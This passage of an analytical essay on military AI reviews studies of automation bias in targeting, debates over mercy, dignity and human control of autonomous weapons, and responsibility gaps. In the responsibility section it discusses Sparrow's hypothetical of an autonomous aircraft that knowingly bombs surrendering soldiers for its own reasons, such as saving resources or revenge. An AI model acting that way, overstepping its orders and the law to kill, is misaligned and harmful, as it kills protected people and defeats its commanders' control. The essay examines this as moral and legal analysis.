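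When the robot disagreed with them, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67.3%. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. A robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. The robot's appearance and way of communicating also made little difference. Online, people reversed themselves in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with a machine that only displayed its answer as text.

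Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot's advice was worthless, but participants had little chance of finding that out. Nobody told them how they were doing, and over 12 rounds the random robot agreed with them about six times, while one with 80% accuracy would have agreed about seven times. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 65% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time should expect it to be right in about two out of three disagreements. The participants' mistake was believing the robot was competent, even though it had told them it could be wrong. Soldiers get such beliefs from their instructors, as the Patriot crews did.

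The aircraft task was also hard for its participants, who on average got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Participants who did well in practice had more reason to trust their own judgment, and they relied on it more. Those who got all five rounds right later changed their answers on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

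Human advisers have much the same influence. In the aircraft experiment, the most persuasive adviser was a human analyst with extensive training, though people preferred the AI when the adviser was still being tested. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

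That dilemma had no right answer, so it can't show whether cadets catch errors, and the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. But some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and the group advised by the robot still shifted as often as the other group. Surveys of how far officers trust AI, such as the one at two American war colleges in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), may therefore be a poor guide to what the same officers would do. Replacing the software with a human analyst also wouldn't by itself make the approving officer more careful.

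### Does it help to know about AI?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on an AI's advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The 16% figure rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

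These rates count changes to both right and wrong answers, so the lowest rate is not necessarily the best. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of correct responses to the AI's advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. When the AI gave wrong advice in these rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex and several other differences.

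Kahn and colleagues take this as initial evidence that training can reduce automation bias, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also came from one country instead of nine, and answered three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. If education about AI explained the gap, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer of these errors, but the analysis found no significant difference by AI background. Military discipline, motivation or selection could explain the gap just as well.

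The percentages also appear to count only people who changed their answer. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI, and kept that answer when the AI agreed, would not be among the 8.3%, but a real reviewer who did that would have approved a wrong target.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described in the survey as extensively tested, whereas the description hardly affected the civilians. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible outside the experiment, but here the tested and untested advisers were equally unreliable, so the description misled the cadets. A manufacturer that exaggerates its testing could mislead careful officers in the same way.

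### Too little trust

In two experiments described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

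Participants in the experiments had no superior demanding more targets, which helps explain why the results differ from the case of the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a program more than it deserves, the fault lies with senior officers and not with the operator's psychology. They interpret the reports from Gaza as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had accepted.

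Being reluctant to approve strikes is also different from being able to tell wrong targets from right ones. An officer who approves fewer strikes of every kind raises *c* and *r* together, and the share of wrong targets stays the same. But reluctance to cause collateral damage can save the families of correctly identified targets.

Some apparent distrust comes from how researchers count it. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", meaning the rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, for cadets and civilians alike. But the advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so for the figure to be accurate, people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. The figure seems to include everyone who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

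An Australian experiment provides a clearer case of people disregarding software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet watched 12 films of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and the cadet could shoot the stranger with a simulated remote gun. The stranger carried either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. Some films had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected whether cadets made the right choice.

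In one series of films, the cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the statistical model is an ordinary logistic one, its coefficients imply about 93% correct decisions for the rifle and 29% for the camera in the clearer footage. Accurate labels could have helped, but they did not noticeably reduce these mistaken shootings. The cadets may have ignored the labels because Dobos and colleagues had told them that labels could be wrong. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

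The people who relied least on the machine generally had the best view of their own.

| Study | What people had to go on | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of an image shown for less than a second | Reversed 58–67% of the answers that the robot disputed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | An aircraft with features partly or wholly hidden | Changed 23% of all answers, perhaps nearly half of those the adviser disputed |
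| Kahn and colleagues | The same kind of aircraft, in the easier rounds | Switched to a wrong answer on 8% (cadets) or 18% (civilians) of the occasions when the AI was wrong |
| Dobos and colleagues | A 20-second film of the scene | Made no significantly better or worse decisions |

The studies measured different things and tested different people, so this is only a rough pattern. It suggests that an officer who sees only the program's output is the most likely to follow it when it is wrong.

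### Volunteers at screens and trained crews

Trained crews might do better than these volunteers because they know their task, work in teams, and may be able to ask another unit. Holbrook and colleagues say that their memory game was not meant to resemble real military procedures.

Crews might also do worse than the volunteers in these experiments. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was wrong about half the time, and an army would not buy a system that failed so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. This supports Hawley's view that operators of reliable systems check them less. Volunteers also finish in minutes, before they get bored or tired.

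In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) used more realistic conditions. They tested 36 active-duty American personnel whose job includes finding threats on the seabed. During more than 24 hours awake, the operators searched sonar images once without help and three times with software that highlighted possible threats. The software missed some threats and raised false alarms. While alert, the operators did no better with the software than without it. As they tired, their accuracy with the software held up, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they became more confident about false alarms.

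Commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. If a tired operator is certain that something harmless is a threat, they could send people after it. The operators never worked without the software while tired, so the experiment can't show whether the software protected their accuracy.

The aircraft experiments also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The crew at Dhahran and the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab had no wrong recommendation to reject. How well people reject a machine's wrong recommendations is weak evidence of whether they would notice a missing alert.

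### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Most evidence for the usual remedies is indirect or comes from civilian tasks. One remedy is to have people judge for themselves before they see the machine's advice. Participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments did this, and many still deferred to the machine. Nobody in those experiments saw the advice first, so the experiments didn't test whether answering first helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people reason more carefully reduced overtrust in an AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

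A first judgement is useful in another way if the army records it and acts on disagreements. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time, a program is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The program alone would mark 10% of civilians as enemies. If the army attacks only people whom the program marks as enemies and the reviewer also marked as enemies before seeing the program's answer, 3% of civilians are at risk, but the army attacks 63% of real enemies instead of 90%. Changing the reviewer's first answer to match the program's removes this protection.

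A reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's only if the reviewer has separate information. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. This is better support than most remedies have, but it doesn't show how much a particular source, such as a live video feed, would help a targeting cell.

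Only indirect evidence supports practice with seeded errors, which are mistakes that trainers plant on purpose. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that operators stay more alert if they sometimes see the system fail. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. Smith and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and others in which people who saw an aid make mistakes on easy targets relied on it less, even for difficult targets that it got right. Trainers who plant obvious or very frequent errors could teach crews to reject sound advice.

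Inspectors could also use seeded errors to measure how well reviewers work. If an inspector slips 50 recommendations known to be wrong into an officer's queue and the officer rejects 10, the catch rate is about 20%. The inspector could add recommendations known to be sound to see how many the officer rejects needlessly. Without such a test, an army can only guess which row of the table at the start describes its reviewers. The inspector would need a reliable way to remove the false targets before anyone could attack them.

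Explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. They made the Israeli personnel less averse to the system's advice, which helps only when the advice is sound. Romeo and Conti warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* tested displays of the machine's confidence by comparing two image classifiers, each 80% accurate, one of which was better at estimating when it might be wrong. People relied on that one more appropriately, but only eight people took part in that round.

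The case for limiting reviewers' workload is supported more by arithmetic than by experiments. In the aircraft task, people changed their answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid some features, so nobody can tell which mattered. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes decision-support software's effect on the scale and speed of attacks from its influence on human judgement. If the program recommends 4,000 targets instead of 1,000, a reviewer who still catches 80% of the errors approves 80 wrong targets. The poor reviewer approved the same number from the first 1,000, and this calculation assumes that the good reviewer does no worse with four times the work.

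## Killing that may be lawful but wrong: a child scout in Afghanistan

The experiments on automation bias counted an approval as a mistake only if the target was the wrong one. But people can correctly identify a lawful target and still do wrong by shooting. Paul Scharre, who analysed the operational risk of autonomous weapons, faced such a case as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. Burt (2018), reviewing Scharre's book on these weapons, dates the incident to 2004.

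Scharre describes this case in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a talk. His sniper team climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border at night to watch for Taliban fighters, and found at sunrise that a nearby village could see them. A girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around the soldiers as she and they watched each other. They heard a radio chirping and later realised she had been reporting on them. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived. The gunfight that followed brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

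Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do in a similar situation. They thought they might catch the person and search for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes that shooting her would have been lawful but wrong, and that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

### Was the girl a lawful target?

Scharre calls the girl a combatant because of what she was doing. More precisely, she was a civilian, and civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's guidance on this rule, sets three tests for whether an act counts. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be part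 of the conflict between the two sides.

Scouting can meet all three. The guidance says that a lookout in an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if the ambush would have succeeded without them. The experts who helped prepare the guidance discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover so that she could show attackers the troops' positions. The decisive question for them was how much her information mattered to a particular operation. The girl was in much the same position as that woman if she was guiding the fighters to the soldiers, but she kept her protection if she was only telling her family about strangers on the hill.

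None of the three tests mentions age. Nicholson (2016), in *Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?*, calls this the traditional view and describes a partial exception. Judges at the International Criminal Court, ruling on the charges against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, held that children under 15 who join an armed group lose their protection only while they take part in hostilities. That would have protected the girl before and after she scouted, but not while she was scouting.

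The law already tells attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In an article republished by the Royal Society of Canada, the legal scholar René Provost argues for a stricter rule, under which a target's being a child would itself raise a doubt. Even if the evidence overcomes that doubt, Provost argues, soldiers should use the least harmful means available. They could shoot a child who runs at them firing a rifle. But if a drone finds a child soldier asleep against a tree, the army would have to show that attacking offers a clear military advantage and that no gentler option exists. Birhane (2021) also finds support in the law for applying the tests differently to children.

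By Provost's standard, shooting the girl would probably have been unlawful, because the soldiers could have tried to capture her. But that standard is a proposed interpretation, and lawyers disagree about whether soldiers ever have a duty to capture an enemy they could kill. The soldiers also seem to have understood the radio only later, so while the girl was circling them, they may have had enough doubt for the law to require them to treat her as a civilian.

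Scharre's claim about the machine also needs correcting. The law of war forbids soldiers to attack certain people, but it doesn't require them to attack everyone else. A machine programmed only to obey the law could comply without firing. To kill the girl, it would need a further instruction, such as to attack every lawful target it found. Commanders might well give an autonomous weapon that instruction, so the worry is real, but they could also give it a narrower one.

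### Mercy

The first moral objection that the story supports can be set out in four steps.

1. The law permits some killings that are morally wrong.
2. A person who has a lawful target in view can see what would make the killing wrong, and hold fire.
3. A machine that applies rules cannot do this.
4. Therefore, if machines replace people, they will kill some people whom a soldier would rightly have spared.

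The first step is hard to dispute. *Handle with Care* (2023) argues that an army could obey the laws of war perfectly and still kill wrongfully on a massive scale. The second has well-known examples. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) takes several from the philosopher Michael Walzer, including one that George Orwell recorded in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man in that state looked like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, said of such moments, "It's lawful, but it's awful".

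Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, think it matters that a person can always refuse to kill, even on a whim rather than out of compassion. They also fear that autonomous weapons could use all the force the law permits against every lawful target, all the time. Armies today attack only some of the people they may lawfully attack, partly because individuals hold back.

The best-known reply comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines could behave better than soldiers in battle. Soldiers also kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, whereas a machine has no such feelings and does not have to shoot first to protect itself. Heller (2023) makes a similar point against critics who, in Heller's view, compare machines with an idealised human soldier. Heller argues that the comparison must include the civilians soldiers deliberately kill as well as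 the people they spare.

Suppose that soldiers meet 20 people whom they may lawfully kill but should not. They spare 15 and kill five, but they also kill 30 civilians out of fear or anger, which makes 35 wrongful deaths. A machine without mercy kills all 20 but only ten civilians, all by misidentification, so its total is 30. If the soldiers had killed only 20 civilians, their total would have been 25, and the machine would have been worse. The reply is therefore strong only where cruelty and panic are more common than mercy, and nobody has counted how often soldiers hold fire.

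In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark objects to judging machines against the worst human conduct, because that standard falls whenever human conduct gets worse. Armies could try to improve their soldiers instead. Enemark adds that soldiers have sometimes disobeyed orders for a greater good. A machine feels no anger, but its commander may, and the machine will carry out a vengeful order that its programming allows.

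Another reply is that commanders could write restraint into the orders. A rule against attacking anyone who appears to be a child would have saved the girl, if the software could recognise a child. But nobody drafting rules would have thought of a man holding up his trousers. Software that learned from many cases of human restraint might recognise new situations that call for it, and Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument would be weaker against such a machine. They see few signs that any state plans to build one, and warn that a machine that imitates people might also copy what they do out of fear and hatred.

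Restraint is risky, whoever exercises it. Scharre's team let the girl go and soon had to fight. Provost describes a British patrol in Sierra Leone that hesitated to fire on an armed group of mostly children. The group took the soldiers prisoner, and the assault to free them two weeks later killed between 25 and 150 of the group's members. An enemy who learns that a weapon never fires at children can send more children. Shooting a five-year-old would still be wrong, but these risks explain why an army might be reluctant to give its weapons a broad instruction to be merciful.

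### Dignity

The mercy argument would lose its force if machines held fire as often as good soldiers do. A second objection would apply even then.

1. Every human being has a worth that anyone who kills them must take into account, even in war.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it handles a person only as an object that matches a description.
3. Therefore, a machine that kills someone wrongs that person, even if the target was lawful and a conscientious soldier would have fired too.

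Heyns's remark that targets become "zeros and ones" expresses this view. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that human judgement is part of what justice is, so "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes", as quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky. In a 2018 report on ethics and autonomous weapons, the Red Cross likewise held that it matters how people are killed and how someone decides to kill them, as well as whether they die.

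Critics answer that killing people with a shell or a mine shows them no more respect than killing them with an autonomous weapon. Gunners often fire at map coordinates and never see the people they kill. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that, on a broad definition, autonomous weapons already include missiles that home in on radars, some anti-armour weapons and the guns that defend ships. If these do not violate anyone's dignity, it is unclear why a newer weapon should. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want to keep the dignity objection, admit the difficulty. People programmed the machine and sent it out, and it isn't obvious how their decision differs morally from a soldier's decision to fire.

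The comparison with shells is weaker than it looks, because an artillery officer at least decides to attack a particular place at a particular time. Mines are a much closer comparison, since nobody decides anything when the victim steps on one. But most states have banned anti-personnel mines, mainly because of the harm to civilians, and someone who accepts the dignity objection can say that mines were also wrong because they violated human dignity.

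Shany and Shereshevsky offer a different account of what is lost when a machine kills. As long as a person has to pull the trigger, both the target and the soldier can hope for a change of heart. Once someone has sent an autonomous weapon, the outcome is fixed. This is a reason to treat killing by a person differently from killing by an autonomous weapon, but it applies poorly to some killings by people. A soldier hit by a shell without warning had no time to hope, and someone under a drone usually can't tell whether a pilot is watching.

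The first two premises have a further problem. Suppose one of the Rangers had looked at the girl through a rifle scope, understood that she was a small child, and shot her. Most people would think his act worse than a machine's because he had fully recognized her humanity. Recognizing a person's humanity protects their dignity only if whoever recognizes it is prepared to act on it.

The objection is also hard to apply when it conflicts with saving lives. If autonomous weapons would kill five villagers in an operation where soldiers would kill ten, someone who puts dignity above everything has to accept five more deaths. Shany and Shereshevsky think that a machine that dramatically outperformed people might be justified, but that its supporters would first have to make a strong case. This weaker form of the objection is more plausible, but it no longer supports an absolute ban.

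### Restraint in the people who remain

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz is concerned with how the work affects operators who still approve attacks.

1. To make a moral decision, people need to understand what they are doing, have time to think about it, and make the decision themselves.
2. AI targeting systems turn people into data, reach results that operators cannot follow, and press for quick action.
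3. Operators who work in this way get little practice in moral judgement and gradually lose the ability.
4. Therefore, a person's approval may do little to restrain killing.

Schwarz writes that software recognises fixed categories such as chairs or birds fairly well, but that friendship, enmity and identity are much harder to label. The basis for its classifications may also be hidden. One program learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the pictures. An operator who knows a commander's prejudices may object if the commander keeps choosing targets from one ethnic group, but is much less likely to notice the same prejudice in a program's training data. Schwarz also draws on research suggesting that people credit complicated machines with intentions and defer to them as experts. Over time, this could lead to a "de-skilling" in decisions about life and death.

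Defenders of these systems can point out that bomber crews and gunners have killed from a distance for generations. Distance may even help, because an operator who is in no danger can wait. Schwarz mentions post-traumatic stress among drone operators, which suggests that many of them are troubled by what they do. The Ukrainian pilots who spared a surrendering soldier near Bakhmut saw him only through a drone's camera. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less willing to start military action if AI rather than human analysts had done the intelligence work.

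These cases count against the idea that screens and software always weaken restraint, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that restraint depends on what operators can see and how long they have. The drone pilots saw a man pleading for his life, while the Israeli officer who approved names in 20 seconds saw almost nothing about the men named. But his superiors had also ordered the rapid pace, so his testimony is not enough to establish how much the software itself changed him. Testing the third premise would require measuring the same operators over time, which Schwarz does not do.

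Schwarz accepts that training and long experience with one system might overcome some of these limits. But engineers update the software often, so the system an operator has learned to understand may soon behave differently.

Shany and Shereshevsky are less concerned about software that only recommends targets. They argue that an officer who defers to it still has the formal power to refuse, so the target can still hope for mercy. By that standard, the Israeli officer preserved the dignity of everyone on his list, which seems too generous. Orwell held fire because he saw a man holding up his trousers, and an officer who sees only a name and a score has nothing similar to prompt mercy. An officer who approves a list without looking further may show no more mercy than a machine, and keeping a person in that position would not satisfy the mercy argument.

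### What kind of control would help?

The three objections call for different controls, and better technology could answer some of them more fully than others.

| Objection | What better technology could do | The control it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Machines lack mercy | Answer much of it, if machines learned when to hold fire | A person who can see the target approves each attack |
| Machines violate dignity | Very little, since greater accuracy does not make a machine a moral agent | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people |
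| Operators lose moral restraint | Help or harm, depending on what the system shows them | Conditions on the operator's work |

Requiring a person to approve each attack allows for mercy only if that person can see the target. The message "enemy scout transmitting by radio" could describe the girl accurately and would probably get her killed, whereas a live picture would show a small child with goats. Requiring a live view rules out drones that select people as targets after losing contact with their pilots, which is a real military disadvantage where the enemy jams radio links.

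The dignity objection leads most directly to a ban on weapons that select people as targets, which the Red Cross has proposed. But weapons that target only objects would still endanger people, because many military objects have people in or near them. Enemark gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. It apparently isn't designed to call off an attack if someone walks up to the radar. A rule that protected only soldiers on foot would also let a machine kill a tank crew. Someone who takes dignity seriously has to explain why a machine may kill people inside a vehicle but not beside it. One possible answer is that such a rule is easier to enforce, but that practical reason doesn't justify the distinction morally.

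To preserve operators' restraint, armies would have to change how operators work. They could limit the number of cases in a shift, show operators the surroundings as well as the target, and make clear that nobody will be punished for refusing. Enemark suggests slowing the software down so that it does not overwhelm its users. These changes also matter for decision-support systems, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. They do not settle who should answer for a wrongful death.

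### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

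That last system was the least popular use in all nine countries. People in every country also preferred uses that did not involve killing, by a wider margin in Europe than in China and Taiwan. But the survey did not find general hostility to military AI. Even the autonomous defence system averaged at least 4, the middle of the scale, in every country except the United Kingdom, where it scored 3.89.

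People's general view of AI predicted their answers better than their moral principles did. Those who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of its military uses, as were, to some extent, those readier to use military force. Respondents who said that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were barely less supportive of the six uses overall, although they objected more to the autonomous defence system. Contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. They may have worried about falling behind an enemy, but the survey could not test that explanation.

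These answers cannot settle whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill. The question described a defensive system and "enemy units", which suggests tanks more than a child with a radio, and a different description might have produced different ratings. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. Most importantly, a majority can be wrong about what soldiers owe to the people they might kill, so even unanimous approval of shooting the girl would not have made it right.

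Public opinion may still have some legal weight. The Martens clause, a provision of the law of war that is more than a century old, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Shany and Shereshevsky think lawyers could use it to support a requirement of human control, but its scope is contested. Even if lawyers accepted surveys as evidence of public conscience, this survey would give much stronger support to a rule for autonomous weapons that kill than to a rule for military AI in general.

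## Who is responsible when a machine attacks surrendering soldiers?

If one of the Rangers in Afghanistan had shot the girl, nobody would have wondered who was responsible for her death. When an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly, there may be no person who fairly deserves the blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. The best-known argument that such weapons would create one comes from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, in *Killer Robots* (2007). (Article 36's campaign paper of 2013 has the same title.)

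Sparrow imagines an aircraft that an advanced AI flies without human supervision. The aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI understands that they are surrendering and kills them for its own reasons, not because of a malfunction or confusion about orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the pilot is an AI.

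### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The aircraft's programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may have done their work well. If they warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, whoever used it anyway took on the risk. Sparrow excuses them mainly because the AI learns from experience. The more its choices depend on what it has learned, the less the programmers can predict or control those choices. Blaming the programmers becomes like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

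The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate, but punishing the officer would mean punishing a person for the aircraft's decision. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, and Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But the imagined aircraft picks its own targets for its own reasons, and the officer's orders influence its choices without determining them.

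The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages, restrain it or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks this would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity. They would also have to feel that they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this standard. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war instead of a person would have no moral advantage.

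Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the people it kills. An army that kills without anyone accepting responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, which is close to the dignity objection. The victims' relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why, and laws against war crimes achieve little if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that an occasional accident may be no one's fault, but argues that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. The army could insist on blaming the commander, but that would only move the injustice from the victims to the commander.

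Sparrow expected that a rule requiring human approval would only postpone the problem. People are too slow for some kinds of combat, and an enemy can cut the radio link, as both armies in Ukraine have since found. Even with the rule, a fighter pilot may have to rely on software that labels other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how responsible the pilot is for the shot.

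### Does the argument need an unpredictable machine?

Sparrow's argument requires a machine that makes real choices, since the comparison with artillery shows that unpredictability alone is not enough. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, says that no such weapon exists and that people still use today's weapons as tools, even if they now switch them on instead of pulling a trigger. If a drone attacks a man with his hands up, it is because its software cannot recognise surrender, and its users can find out about that limitation. Sparrow (2015) later took up the more realistic problem of recognising surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* and called it profound but little studied.

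Nobody needs to foresee a particular killing to foresee that there will be one. Suppose one flight in 200 ends in an attack on people who are surrendering. A commander who launches 300 flights cannot say which will go wrong, but the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰

or about 78%. That commander can hardly plead surprise.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that foreseeability closes the responsibility gap entirely, because a commander who chooses to activate a weapon knowing that it might make mistakes is open to blame when it does. This goes too far. Every officer who sends out a patrol knows that a soldier might commit a crime, but nobody blames the officer for every crime. Blame should depend on how likely the mistake was, what the commander did to prevent it and what the alternatives were.

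### Child soldiers and collapsing bridges

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. The adults who send children to fight do not fully control their decisions, yet the children are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone not competent to use it, just as it is to let a learner driver take a car out alone.

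Simpson and Müller accept that gaps in responsibility can exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger, and if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But no adult had armed those boys and sent them to fight, as Joseph Kony did with his child soldiers. Generals and politicians who deploy a machine that is unfit to deal with prisoners are acting much more like Kony than like the boys' parents.

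This answer works well for a machine that is worse than soldiers, but less well for one that is better on the whole and still occasionally kills prisoners, since deploying it may not be negligent. Simpson and Müller compare such cases to a bridge. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses under a seven-tonne truck when the posted limit is five, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood washes it away, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money that others needed more.

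Weapons would work similarly. Public authorities would set a reliability standard, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the stated limits. If all of them did their jobs and the weapon still killed someone wrongly, no one would be to blame. Simpson and Müller consider this acceptable provided that the weapon puts the enemy's civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and that the risk is as low as the technology allows.

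If a machine wrongly kills fewer surrendering soldiers than human troops would, the responsibility gap is more tolerable, but it remains. Suppose troops wrongly kill five of every 1,000 enemies who surrender to them, and a machine kills two. The troops are to blame for the five deaths, but perhaps nobody is to blame for the machine's two. Sparrow's principle still favours using troops, which would be hard to justify to the three additional people who die.

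In practice, many of the culprits would escape trial. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Sparrow could reply that a soldier who escapes trial is still responsible, and that the possibility of a trial may keep the number at five. If commanders learned that nobody would answer for what machines did, they might become careless, and the two deaths caused by the machine could become ten. The comparison therefore has to include how people behave once the weapon is in use.

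### Limits as an extension of the commander's will

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that commanders can set limits before launch that let them control a weapon even while it is out of contact. One example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when nobody is driving bulldozers. The weapon then carries out the commander's decision.

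If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the commander is, in Wood's view, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not all the consequences of throwing it. A person can also be negligent while in control of a weapon. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but is using it criminally.

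Wood's argument covers only part of Sparrow's case. It assumes that users understand the weapon and intend to obey the law, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, which is how Sparrow's aircraft might have come to want revenge. It also works better for bulldozers, which are usually in predictable places, than for surrender, which can happen wherever there are soldiers, at any time. Unless the weapon can recognise surrender, the commander can rule out an attack on surrendering soldiers only by using it where there are no people, for example against missiles in flight.

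A commander who sends out a weapon that will attack infantry even if they surrender has in effect decided beforehand to kill anyone who does. By Wood's reasoning, the commander controls that weapon and is responsible for the result, so there is no responsibility gap. The launch is wrong because of the decision to kill people who surrender.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most detailed philosophical account of what control requires. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper extends the theory to decisions that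 people carry out through machines.

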